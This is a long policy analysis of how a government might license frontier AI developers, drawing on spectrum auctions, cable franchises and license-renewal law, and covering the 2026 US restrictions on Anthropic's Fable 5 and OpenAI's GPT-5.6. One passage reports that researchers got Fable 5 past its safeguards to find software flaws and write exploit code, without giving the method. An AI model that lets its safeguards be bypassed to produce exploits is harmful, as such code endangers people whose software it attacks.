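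Then the engineers found room for a fifth license, and the government switched to a simpler rising auction. It reserved the largest license for a newcomer and limited each bidder to one license. Thirteen companies took part. The bidding lasted 150 rounds, from March 6 to April 27, 2000, and raised £22.48 billion, compared with press forecasts of £2 billion to £5 billion. All four incumbents won licenses. The reserved license went for about £4.4 billion to TIW, a company largely owned by Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong.

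Hutchison was an experienced operator. It had built up Orange, one of the four incumbents, and had sold its stake the year before. Within months of the auction it sold 35 percent of its holding in TIW to a Dutch and a Japanese phone company, at a price that valued the license at about £6 billion. The new network opened in March 2003 under the name Three. It lost money for years but remained a separate competitor until 2025, when it merged with Vodafone's British business.

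The other large auctions of 2000 went worse for newcomers.

| Country | Incumbents | Licenses sold | Newcomers that won | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4 | 5, one reserved | 1 | Built a network and competed for 22 years |
| Netherlands | 5 | 5 | None | Only one weak newcomer bid |
| Germany | 4 | 6 | 2 | Neither opened a 3G network |

The Dutch government had expected to raise about $8.5 billion but raised $2.5 billion. An AI regulator that offered five licenses to a market with five leading developers could see a similar shortfall.

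In Germany the government let the bidding decide whether there would be four, five or six licensees. Two newcomers were among the last six bidders, and the auction could have ended then with total bids of DM 63 billion. The incumbents kept bidding for extra frequencies, hoping to force the newcomers out, but eventually gave up. All six still got licenses, but Hoppe and colleagues note that together they paid DM 35 billion more. One newcomer, a joint venture of Telefónica and Sonera, stopped operating in 2002. The other, MobilCom, handed back its license the following year.

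The German incumbents may have miscalculated. Hoppe and colleagues cite an investment bank that valued each license at €14.75 billion with six firms in the market and €15.88 billion with five. On those figures, five firms would have gained only about €5.7 billion in total by excluding a sixth, which would have been willing to pay almost three times as much for a license. Incumbents can evidently damage a newcomer by driving up its costs even when they can't keep it out. They have less opportunity to do so when the number of licenses is fixed and each company can hold only one.

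### NextWave and the unpaid bids

The FCC tried to help newcomers by lending them money. Congress had told it to give small businesses and firms owned by women or minorities a chance, so in 1996 it sold 493 mobile phone licenses that only such firms could buy. Winners could pay over ten years at a low interest rate, and for the first six years they owed only the interest.

The bidders promised $10.2 billion. After adjusting for the population and bandwidth that each license covered, Bazelon and colleagues find that small firms bid more than two and a half times as much as the winners of an earlier auction open to large companies. Competition among the small firms raised prices enough to cancel the discounts the FCC had given them, and several firms soon defaulted.

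The largest winner was NextWave, a start-up that bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licenses. It made a down payment and signed promissory notes for the rest, then filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC had already asked Congress to stop defaulting licensees from using bankruptcy to keep their licenses (Gregson 1997, *FCC Asks Congress for New Auction Legislation and Procedures*), but Congress did not act in time. The FCC canceled NextWave's licenses because of a missed payment and auctioned them again in early 2001 for almost $16 billion.

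The FCC had to undo the sale. In *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc.* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that canceling NextWave's licenses was illegal. Section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code forbids the government to revoke a bankrupt company's license solely because the company has not paid a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. Any further regulatory motive the FCC had made no difference, because the failure to pay only had to trigger the cancellation, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *High Court Rebukes FCC in NextWave*. By then, much of the spectrum had lain unused for years. NextWave sold some of its licenses to large phone companies, and in 2005 Verizon bought the company itself for about $3 billion.

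An AI regulator could avoid this outcome by collecting the whole price before it issued a license. To let newcomers pay over time, it would first need Congress to add an exception to bankruptcy law. The ruling covers only cancellation for unpaid debts, so a regulator could presumably still revoke the license of a bankrupt developer that had stopped guarding its models.

### Whether the highest bidder would be the safest developer

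Binmore and Klemperer's main argument for auctions is that companies know more than officials about what a license is worth, and bidding forces them to reveal it. This is less persuasive for AI, because a safety regulator most needs to know which developer is least dangerous. A high bid is weak evidence of that and may even be a bad sign.

Suppose two developers at an auction would each earn $12 billion from a license before paying for safety. One plans to spend $3 billion on safety, so it can bid up to $9 billion. The other can bid up to $11 billion and win because it plans to spend only $1 billion on safety.

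The risk of an accident would hardly affect developers' bids in an auction. If a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected damage is $5 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $0.2 billion. The winner of an auction also tends to be the most optimistic bidder, and a developer that is too optimistic about profits may also be too optimistic about the safety of its models.

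The obvious remedy is to screen applicants for safety first and then auction the licenses among those that pass. Binmore and Klemperer do not object to quality standards that a government sets clearly in advance. Britain, for example, required each 3G licensee to build a network covering 80 percent of the population by 2007. ControlAI's training license involves a screen but no auction. A screen is enough if the government does not cap the number of licenses or if fewer developers pass than the cap allows.

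With a simple pass mark, though, a developer gains nothing by being safer than the minimum. The regulator could give the safest applicants a bidding credit, which makes a bid count for more than the bidder pays. In the example, a 25 percent credit would make the careful developer's $9 billion bid count as $11.25 billion, enough to win. The regulator would need a reliable test for awarding the credit, perhaps an independent inspection against RAND's security levels. If officials relied on their general impression of a developer instead, the process would in effect be a merit hearing.

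A newcomer may be unwilling to spend $2 billion to qualify for an auction it could lose. The regulator could extend the idea of a preliminary ruling by holding the auction after a cheap first review and inspecting only the winner's finished facilities. If the winner failed the inspection, it would lose a deposit and the runner-up would get its chance. Without the deposit, developers might bid for licenses they had little hope of qualifying for. Britain asked for deposits of at most £100 million from companies that were bidding billions, and its advisers later considered this their main mistake.

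A lottery among developers that pass a serious safety review looks more sensible for AI than lotteries were for cellular phones. The review would discourage speculators like those who applied in the 1980s, and a university that passed would have the same chance as Google. But if eight developers entered a draw for one $10 billion license, with a two-year wait, each one's chance would be worth only about $0.9 billion, so none should enter if qualifying cost more than that. The law would also have to prohibit quick resale, or the winner could sell the license for what the government could have raised at auction.

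Merit hearings would let officials assess safety directly, but they would also let governments favor well-connected companies. Binmore and Klemperer report that the merit-based "beauty contests" for 3G licenses in Spain and Sweden led to lawsuits and long political arguments, and that some governments chose this method because it let them favor national champions. If the number of licenses has to be capped, the best arrangement is probably to judge safety against published standards and auction the licenses among the developers that meet them.

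### Whether the bids would take money from safety

A rich AI developer would presumably spend as much on safety as the law and its own interests required, however much it had paid for its license. A developer that pays $5 billion for a license can't spend the same $5 billion on security, and phone companies similarly complained that high bids would force them to raise prices and cut investment. Binmore and Klemperer answer that the bid is a sunk cost. If the government suddenly refunded the license fees ten years later, they argue, the companies would go on charging whatever price earned them the most, and their shareholders would keep the refund.

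Paying for a license leaves a newcomer with limited funds less to spend on development. If it has raised $8 billion and pays $6 billion for a license, it has $2 billion left for chips, staff and security. Evidence from mobile phone licenses is mixed on whether newcomers can still afford to build after paying. By the summer of 2001, at least four of the five British winners, including the newcomer, had arranged the money for their networks, but Hoppe and colleagues thought it almost certain that the German newcomers could not afford to build theirs.

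Binmore and Klemperer also concede that companies made poorer by their bids may be more willing to collude illegally, because they could not pay the fines anyway. For the same reason, fines for breaking safety rules might not deter an AI developer that was nearly out of money. Two of the British winners said the high price encouraged them to launch 3G services faster. That benefited phone customers, but an AI regulator would not want a licensee to rush its training to earn back its bid.

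The regulator could reduce these risks by making bidders show, before the auction, that they had set aside enough money for security. It could also charge a share of revenue instead of a lump sum, so that a newcomer would pay little until it had customers. Binmore and Klemperer advised against this for phone licenses, partly because a charge on revenue acts like a sales tax. They particularly disliked letting companies bid the percentage. The US government tried that with oil leases, and speculators offered enormous shares to win them. A company that had promised 80 percent of its revenue would develop a field only if the oil was worth more than five times what it cost to produce. An AI developer that had promised too large a share might likewise hold a license for years without training anything.

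Alternatively, the government could spend the proceeds on safety. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for computing power, weighted by risk, with the auction revenue going to AI infrastructure and audits in emerging economies. If the licensing agency cost $100 million a year, as in the earlier example, a single $5 billion bid would fund it for 50 years. But an agency that relied on auction revenue would gain from a scarcity of licenses, as New York City did from a scarcity of taxi medallions, so it would be safer to send the money to the Treasury and let Congress set the agency's budget.

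### Reserving a license for a university or public developer

A university will not outbid OpenAI, and a public laboratory that did would only move public money from one account to another. A set-aside avoids this problem by reserving a license for one class of applicants. The Congressional Research Service (2004) notes that the government assigns radio frequencies for public safety and federal use instead of auctioning them. A licensing law could likewise assign one license, free of charge, to a public developer or a group of universities that met the same safety criteria as everyone else. If several groups applied, they could combine their applications, or the regulator could choose among them on merit. A merit contest would be less objectionable here than usual because no private company would receive a windfall.

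The law would have to define who qualifies for a set-aside, and the regulator would have to keep checking that license holders still do. A public developer will probably need engineers and chips from private companies, and one of those companies could end up running the project. These companies should not be able to direct the training, take the weights or buy the license. In 1997 the FCC counted 484 of the first 608 winners of spectrum licenses as members of the groups Congress wanted to help, but that was before NextWave went bankrupt and Verizon bought it. To find out whether a set-aside was working, a regulator would have to look at who controlled the licenses ten years later.

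A license is also of little use without computing power. Bornstein and Bedi think the cost of computation has already marginalized academics and smaller companies. Britain had a similar problem with its new phone company, which would not have a national network for years. The government tried to make the incumbents carry the newcomer's calls at a regulated price. Two of them sued and won. The government later won on appeal, but by then two incumbents had agreed to carry the calls voluntarily. The equivalent for AI would be to require the large cloud companies to rent chips to the reserved licensee at a regulated price. They would probably sue too, and someone would still have to pay the rental fees.

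Incumbents might support a set-aside if they expected nobody to use it. In the example with four firms, each incumbent earns 20 while the fifth license is unused and 14 once someone uses it to compete. The law could give the reserved licensee perhaps three years to begin a training run and, if it missed that deadline, offer the license to any qualified newcomer. Or the law could issue the public license in addition to the cap, so that leaving it unused would not reduce the number of licenses available to private applicants.

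Reserving licenses for newcomers has a drawback if incumbents would use them better. Hoppe and colleagues give an example in which a new license would lower an incumbent's costs but not a newcomer's, so reserving it adds a competitor but gives up the saving. For AI, a weak licensee could also be a security risk, which is a good reason to hold a university to the same security standard as a company and to leave the license unissued until an eligible applicant can meet it.

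## How long a license should last: terms, renewal and sunset clauses

A government that has chosen its licensees also has to decide when their licenses end. New York's taxi medallions never expire, while American phone companies typically get their frequencies for 10 or 15 years and expect to renew them. A law on frontier AI could set an end date for a single training permission, for a developer's license, or for the licensing law itself.

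A permission for one training run ends when the run does. Incumbents then have to apply for each new run, as newcomers do, and nobody can hold a place at the frontier just by having got there first. The weakness is that start-ups may struggle to raise money. A start-up with permission for its first model can't promise investors that the government will let it train a second, and investors will probably trust an incumbent's record more.

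If the government doesn't cap the number of licenses, newcomers can apply at any time, so the expiry of an existing license does little for them. It mainly makes the holder prove again that it meets the criteria. Under a cap, an expiring license may be a newcomer's only way in. If five licenses with five-year terms all expire on the same day, a newcomer that becomes ready at a random moment waits two and a half years on average for the next opening. If one expires each year, the average wait is six months. Staggering the dates costs the government almost nothing, but it helps newcomers only if holders sometimes lose their licenses at renewal.

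If the law itself lapses, nobody needs a license, and newcomers and incumbents can train whatever they can afford.

### Bidding for the right to serve a market

Economists had assumed that where a single firm can serve everyone at the lowest cost, as with water pipes, the government must regulate its prices. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz argued that the government could instead invite many firms to bid for a franchise, the exclusive right to serve the market, and choose the one that promised customers the lowest price. With enough bidders, the price would fall to about the cost of the service. The phone auctions worked differently because firms bid by offering money to the government. A firm that buys a monopoly for a lump sum can still charge a monopoly price. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) reviews the debate that followed Demsetz's proposal.

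Williamson (1976) answered that the trouble would start after the award, because no contract can cover everything that might happen over many years. AI is an extreme case. Suppose a developer won a five-year license by promising to sell a cheap model at today's price. If prices fell at the rate Du estimates for the cheapest class, the promised price would be about 23 times the going rate by the end of the license. The contract would therefore need a clause for adjusting the price, and officials would have to audit costs and argue about quality, much as they would if they regulated the company.

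Williamson's main example was Oakland, California. In 1970 the city asked for bids to build and run a cable television system for 15 years, and promised the contract to whoever offered the lowest monthly fee for basic service. It left the price of the other channels for later. The winning bid proved misleading, and the city and the company quarreled over prices, quality and delays. Oakland had the right to take over the equipment and hand it to another operator, but was unable or unwilling to do so.

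One city is weak evidence, and later studies gave Demsetz more support. Crocker and Masten report that Robin Prager found adequate competition for most franchises in 92 Massachusetts communities, and that most winners broadly kept their promises. Mark Zupan found lower cable prices where more firms had bid. But in Prager's national survey, more than a fifth of communities reported problems such as major disputes, construction delays or poor service. Neither researcher could say whether ordinary regulation would have done better, because few places had tried it for the same service.

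### Why the holder usually wins renewal

Williamson also doubted that a newcomer could compete on equal terms when the contract ran out. The holder's staff know the equipment and each other. A rival has to buy the equipment, and the two sides can argue at length over its price. Officials may not want to admit they chose badly the first time. An AI licensee would have all these advantages, plus a working model and millions of users.

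The cable figures support Williamson on this point. According to Crocker and Masten, Zupan found that only 7 of 3,516 American cable communities, or about 0.2 percent, had failed to renew with the existing operator. Operators seem to have exploited their position only a little. Zupan compared 59 renewed franchises with 66 new ones and found significant differences in only two of six terms, channel capacity and the price of the leading pay service. He thought operators held back because they cared about their reputations, faced penalty clauses, and knew that a city could run the system itself. This is somewhat reassuring for customers, but not for a company hoping to replace the operator.

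American law also favors the holder. The Town of Carlisle's *Cable Franchise Renewal Fact Sheet* (2018) says the federal renewal process is meant to protect the incumbent's rights as well as the community's interests. Under *47 USC 546*, the review can begin three years before the franchise expires. In the formal process, a city can refuse renewal only for particular failings, such as bad service or an inadequate proposal. It cannot refuse because someone else made a better offer. *Group W Cable, Inc. v. City of Santa Cruz* (Schwarzer, 1987) describes a holder that sued to stop the city from ending its franchise, partly on the ground that the contract renewed automatically.

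Broadcast license renewal in the United States also favors the incumbent. For decades a rival could challenge a station's renewal and ask the FCC to compare the two, but the commission nearly always sided with the station. In a famous exception, it took a Boston television channel away from WHDH in 1969. In 1996 Congress barred the FCC from considering whether someone else would do better, so a station that has served the public and committed no serious violations now gets another eight years.

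A similar rule for AI would suit an open-ended regime, where renewing one license doesn't keep anyone else out. Under a cap, it would make the first licenses effectively permanent. But a clean safety record is evidence, and a regulator should not ignore it. As a compromise, the regulator could renew most licenses routinely and open only the one with the worst inspection results to competition. Replacing the worst of the three licensees in the earlier example more than halved the yearly chance of a theft. Holders would also have a reason to exceed the minimum standard, as long as inspectors could tell which holders were safer.

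### How many years an investment needs

Short terms give newcomers more chances but may discourage everyone from investing. Suppose a developer spends $30 billion on a cluster, a large group of linked chips with its building and power supply, and earns $10 billion a year from it after running costs. At a discount rate of 15 percent, the earnings over n years are worth, in billions of today's dollars:

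10 × (1 − 1.15⁻ⁿ) / 0.15

| License term | Value of the earnings | Payment needed at the end to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $16.3 billion | $18.2 billion |
| 3 years | $22.8 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 4 years | $28.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 years | $33.5 billion | None |

The developer breaks even after about four years and four months. If its license might end sooner, it needs some assurance that it could sell the hardware, or that its successor or the government would buy it out.

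A newcomer would need a longer term, because investors usually demand a higher return from a company without a track record. At a required return of 25 percent, the same cluster takes more than six years to pay for itself. The newcomer may also have to build the cluster first. If that takes two years and a five-year term starts when the license is granted, only three years of earnings remain. The term should therefore start when the cluster is ready, with a deadline for finishing it so that nobody holds a license without using it.

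The FCC originally planned three-year licenses for wireless frequencies around 3.5 gigahertz. A holder could get two consecutive terms at the start, but was promised nothing afterwards. Industry groups objected that three years was too short to recover some kinds of investment (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang 2017, *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*). In 2018 the FCC switched to renewable ten-year licenses. Milgrom and colleagues also note that any license without a prospect of renewal eventually becomes a "lame duck", with too little time left to justify new spending. An AI developer nearing the end of such a license might neglect its security or rush one last training run.

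Developers that rent their chips face a similar problem. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) finds that AI companies mostly secure their largest clusters with contracts of four or five years. A company with a three-year license could spend two years paying for chips it could no longer use to train a frontier model. Smaller developers more often sign for one to three years, which would suit a short license better. But in early 2026 suppliers had so many customers that they could insist on longer contracts and larger advance payments.

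### What the hardware would be worth afterwards

Oakland's cables were useful only in Oakland, but a developer that lost its license to train could still run existing models on its AI chips or rent the chips to someone else. How much that would bring in depends on how fast the chips lose value, and the evidence on that conflicts.

Brightman, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. By his figures, an H100 chip made a $36,000 profit in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) gives a plausible explanation. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a data center with a fixed power supply may earn more by replacing older chips that still work. An H100 is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output.

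The chips last much longer than that. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, finds that Google and Microsoft's cloud services kept older GPU models for about seven to nine years and retired them for reasons other than failure. But Zeoli agrees that a chip earns most of its money early.

Chip rents in 2026 were also evidence against Brightman. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that some customers renewed at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reports that by September, four years after its launch, the H100 cost $3.28 an hour on one trading platform, about half the price of the much newer B200. These higher rents may not last. In late November, 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) put the rise over the year at nearly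 60 percent, but relayed a view that tighter credit might explain it. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

A short license does limited harm whether old chips keep their value or quickly lose it. If they keep it, a developer can sell or rent them when its license ends. If they are worthless after three years, the developer has to recover its money in that time anyway, so a longer license wouldn't help. The $30 billion cluster would then have to earn about $13.1 billion a year to be worth building. A short license does more harm when the hardware still earns good money for the licensee but nobody else will pay much for it.

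That case is realistic, because selling a whole cluster is hard. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that owners rarely move a rack of chips after installing it, and that the credit agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, three companies that rent out computing power, restrict sales of the servers. A forced buy-out would need the lenders' agreement or a law that overrode them. The parties would also have to agree on a price. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes several ways to value a chip, including its original cost minus depreciation, what it will earn for its owner, and what a buyer would pay today. After three years, these methods could give very different prices for the example cluster.

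| Basis for the price | Value after three years |
|---|---|
| Brightman's three-year life | Close to zero |
| Cost, written off evenly over four years | $7.5 billion |
| Sum that gives the owner a 15% return | $10.9 billion |
| Cost, written off evenly over six years | $15 billion |
| Three more years of earnings at $10 billion | $22.8 billion |

This is Williamson's valuation problem with much larger sums. The license could reduce the problem by setting a price formula at the start, such as audited cost written off over five years, though the holder would then have a reason to inflate its costs. The new licensee should be free to decline the hardware. Otherwise a newcomer with a cheaper way to train would first have to pay billions for its predecessor's old chips.

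For most purposes, a long license with frequent inspections would be better than a short one. The regulator could license a developer for seven or eight years and still review its security arrangements before every large training run. A short term is useful mainly when the number of licenses is capped, since an existing licensee then has to leave before a newcomer can enter.

### Licenses that are always for sale

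Weyl and Zhang (2022), in *Depreciating Licenses*, propose avoiding the choice between long and short terms with a license that never expires but is always for sale. Each year the holder declares a price, pays the government a fixed percentage of it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price.

If the annual fee is 10 percent of the declared value, a developer that declares $20 billion pays $2 billion a year and must sell the license to a newcomer that offers $20 billion. Declaring $10 billion would halve the fee, but the developer might then have to sell the license for half of what it is worth. Declaring $40 billion would deter more buyers but raise the fee to $4 billion a year. An incumbent that bought a second license and shelved it would have to keep paying the fee for as long as it wanted to keep rivals out.

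Whether the holder declares an honest price depends on how likely a buyer is. Let v be what the license is worth to the holder, V the price it declares, t the fee rate, and p(V) the chance that someone buys at that price during the year. The holder's average gain from its choice of price is:

p(V) × (V − v) − t × V

If a license holder has named an honest price, raising it by a dollar brings in p dollars more on average, where p is the chance each year that someone would pay the license's full value, and adds t dollars in fees, where t is the fee rate. The holder therefore has a reason to change the price unless p equals t. With a 10 percent fee, p would have to be about one in ten.

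Buyers of a frontier AI license would be much rarer than that, because they would have to pass a security review first and a ban on second licenses would exclude the other incumbents. Suppose the yearly chance of a sale is only 2 percent, whether the developer declares a price of $20 billion or $10 billion. Declaring the lower price saves it $1 billion in fees and adds an expected loss of $0.2 billion, so it would declare too little. The government would lose revenue, but a newcomer that had passed the review could buy the license for less than it is worth.

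But the holder might learn about the newcomer in advance, because a security review takes months and is hard to hide. In Milgrom and colleagues' version, the declared price binds the holder for a year. For AI, it should bind from the day a buyer applies for clearance until the regulator decides, even if that takes more than a year. The law would also have to let a developer finish any training run already under way when the buyer applies, or developers would not risk starting long ones.

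Model weights are a harder problem. A radio frequency works equally well for whoever holds it, but a license to train is worth most to a company that already has a good model. Suppose losing the license would cost the holder $20 billion because its model would soon fall behind, while a newcomer starting from nothing could make only $8 billion from it. If the holder honestly priced the license at what it would lose, the newcomer wouldn't buy. Including the weights in the sale might close the gap between the two values, but every transfer creates another opportunity for theft, and the seller could secretly keep a copy. The buyer would also need the engineers who know the model's faults, and they couldn't be forced to move with the license.

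Milgrom and colleagues offer a simpler alternative, the foothold auction, which probably suits AI better. The regulator auctions each license every three years, but the current holder keeps a stake of about 70 percent. If the final price is $20 billion, a holder who wins pays $6 billion, and a holder who loses receives $14 billion. That is more than the $10.9 billion the example cluster still had to recover after three years. Newcomers would know the auction date far enough ahead to get their clearance in time. However, they would have to raise the full $20 billion in cash, while the holder would need only $6 billion.

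### When the law itself expires

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The best argument for one is fast technical change. Training a model of a given capability takes less and less compute, so after five years a fixed compute threshold would miss many models as capable as those that prompted the law. Legislators might also have learned by then that they had exaggerated some dangers and overlooked others. They seldom reopen an old law unless something forces them to, as an expiry date would.

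An end date also limits how much a licensee can lose when the cap is lifted. Suppose a cap adds $2 billion a year to each licensee's profit. At a 15 percent discount rate, a buyer would pay up to $13.3 billion for that extra profit if it expected the cap to last forever, but only $6.7 billion if it expected the cap to end in five years. New York's last taxi medallion buyers might have suffered much less if their cap had had an end date they believed in.

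They might well not have. Congress created a temporary tax credit for corporate research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. Each renewal gives companies another occasion to lobby. In the earlier example with a cap of three, the scarcity rent was $2.3 billion per license. If a campaign raised the chance of keeping the cap by 10 percentage points, each licensee could profitably spend up to $230 million on it, while a newcomer that doesn't exist yet would spend nothing to oppose it. The government may also come to like the arrangement, as many American cities did with cable. *Video Killed the Franchise Star* (2006) describes how they protected the existing operator from competition and took a share of its monopoly profits.

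A law can lapse even when hardly anyone wants it to. The US program that required dangerous chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists expired in July 2023. The House had voted overwhelmingly to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. If an AI law lapsed the same way, developers could immediately stop guarding their models.

A legislature could make the duties to protect model weights and report accidents permanent, but have the cap lapse after five years unless the regulator published a safety reason for keeping it and the legislature agreed. If the legislature failed to act, new firms could enter but would still have to meet the security rules. The vote should come at least a year before the cap expires, because a developer deciding whether to build a $30 billion cluster needs to know how many competitors it will have.

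## Suspending and revoking a license

A regulator needs a way to act before a license expires. For example, it might find that a developer has left its model weights unprotected when the developer's license still has six years to run.

The regulator could suspend a license, withdrawing it temporarily, or revoke it, withdrawing it permanently before its term ends. Non-renewal is milder, because the developer keeps its license for the full term but doesn't get another. The regulator could also leave the license in place but stop the developer from releasing a particular model, or make the developer take it off the market.

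A developer that loses only its license to train can keep selling its existing models, unless the law also covers deployment. Its customers would stop getting improved models, but a ban on deployment would suddenly leave them without a supplier.

### A scale of sanctions

A licensing law could match the sanction to the breach, roughly as follows:

| Sanction | Breach it might suit | What the developer could still do |
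|---|---|---|
| Order to fix a fault | Late accident report | Train and sell as before |
| Daily fine | Missed deadline for the fix | Train and sell as before |
| Limit on training compute | Poor forecasts of a model's abilities | Train smaller models |
| Block on one model | Safeguards that users can easily bypass | Train, and sell other models |
| Suspension | Serious gap in the protection of weights | Sell existing models |
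| Revocation | Repeated or deliberate deception | Sell existing models at most |

A suspension can do lasting damage. If the leaders' training runs grow fivefold a year, then after a developer's six-month suspension its rivals' runs will be 2.2 times as large as when it stopped. An incumbent could live on revenue from its existing models during a suspension, but a newcomer with no product yet would have only its investors' money. For a first offense, a limit on training compute would often be fairer to a newcomer than a complete stop.

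Section 558 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* already sets default US rules for withdrawing a license. An agency must first give the licensee written notice of the facts that might justify withdrawal and a chance to show that it complies or to start complying. The agency can skip both steps if the breach was willful or if "public health, interest, or safety" requires it. A regulator that considers frontier AI dangerous enough to license could probably invoke public safety in most serious cases.

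The same section protects incumbents at renewal. If a licensee applies on time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the license doesn't expire until the agency makes its final decision. If the number of licenses were capped, an agency that took two years to decide would keep a newcomer waiting for two more years, even if it eventually refused the renewal.

A licensee can usually ask a court to overturn a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency had no power to make. The Constitution also requires fair procedure. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer's license after a horse tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court held that the state could suspend the license before a hearing but had to offer a prompt one afterwards. An AI regulator could do the same in an emergency.

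### The restrictions of summer 2026

The US government restricted frontier models in 2026 without a licensing law. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of the models' hacking ability to decide which ones were covered.

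The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license for developing or releasing AI. This doesn't stop officials from using powers they have under other laws, which they did ten days later.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations to help them defend their software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

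The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export license for certain activities. An essay for the Harvard Law Review reports that the order required a license for the two models by name, but expresses doubt that offering access to them counts as an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

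The choice of law mattered because the export statute, reproduced in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), exempts the department from section 558 and from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. So Anthropic had no statutory right to notice or to a chance to fix the problem first. It could probably still have sued on constitutional grounds or argued that the department had exceeded its powers.

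Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic reports that eight other models, most of them older and weaker, could write the same code. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

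By then OpenAI was under pressure too, because two White House offices had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* objects to making this kind of process "the long-term default".

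Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a full release, which followed on July 9. CAISI had run more tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. A start-up with 50 employees would find it harder to send experts for this.

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the beginning of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The threshold for coverage is classified, and officials share it with developers "as appropriate". Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy, with good reason, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will face a month of government testing. Semafor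 noted that companies the White House hadn't briefed might have to decide whether to join without reading the terms.

### Whether this was licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government had in effect begun to license frontier models. The center, a liberal think tank, concedes that no single step amounted to licensing, but says that together the steps let the administration set the standards for new models, choose who gets them early and decide when the public does. It doubts that OpenAI felt free to refuse limits on its model, because the company accepted them two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's off the market.

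A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), however, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account.

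The center is right about Anthropic, which could not lawfully offer the two models to foreigners until the government agreed. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker, because a company can have its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The controls were also applied unevenly. On June 22 OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivaled Mythos, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found that the update met little political resistance. A newcomer could be worse off under these improvised controls than under an ordinary licensing regime, which would publish its criteria, set a procedure for applying and treat similar models alike.

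All these restrictions governed release, not training. Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained the models, and neither needed permission to start on the next one. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees came closest to an exception, because it could have slowed work inside the company if it had lasted.

Existing law would not allow the government to do much more. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before these events, concludes that a full licensing regime would need new legislation. It adds that export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone may freely download and share. The government would therefore have had trouble using those rules against an open model. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to any use of export controls on software, because such controls depend on tracking physical goods.

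### Why developers might not believe the threat

Suppose a licensee could save $2 billion by neglecting its security. Inspectors have an even chance of noticing, and losing the license would cost the licensee $20 billion. Neglect would lose it money on average if it thinks that inspectors who notice will revoke the license more than one time in five. If it expects a $1 billion fine instead, its average penalty is only $0.5 billion, leaving it $1.5 billion ahead.

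A regulator may be reluctant to revoke a license if much of the economy depends on the licensee. If n licensees of equal size serve a market and one closes, each of the others has to produce 1/(n − 1) more to replace it. That is 11 percent more with ten licensees but 50 percent more with three, and the remaining two may not have enough chips to do it. In the 2025 figures cited earlier, Anthropic received 40 percent of companies' spending on language models, so its competitors would have had to grow by two-thirds to take over its customers. The government may also be a customer. OpenAI, for example, has a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems.

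The threat of revocation is therefore weaker under a cap on licenses and stronger when newcomers enter. Even a regulator concerned only with safety has a reason to favor open entry.

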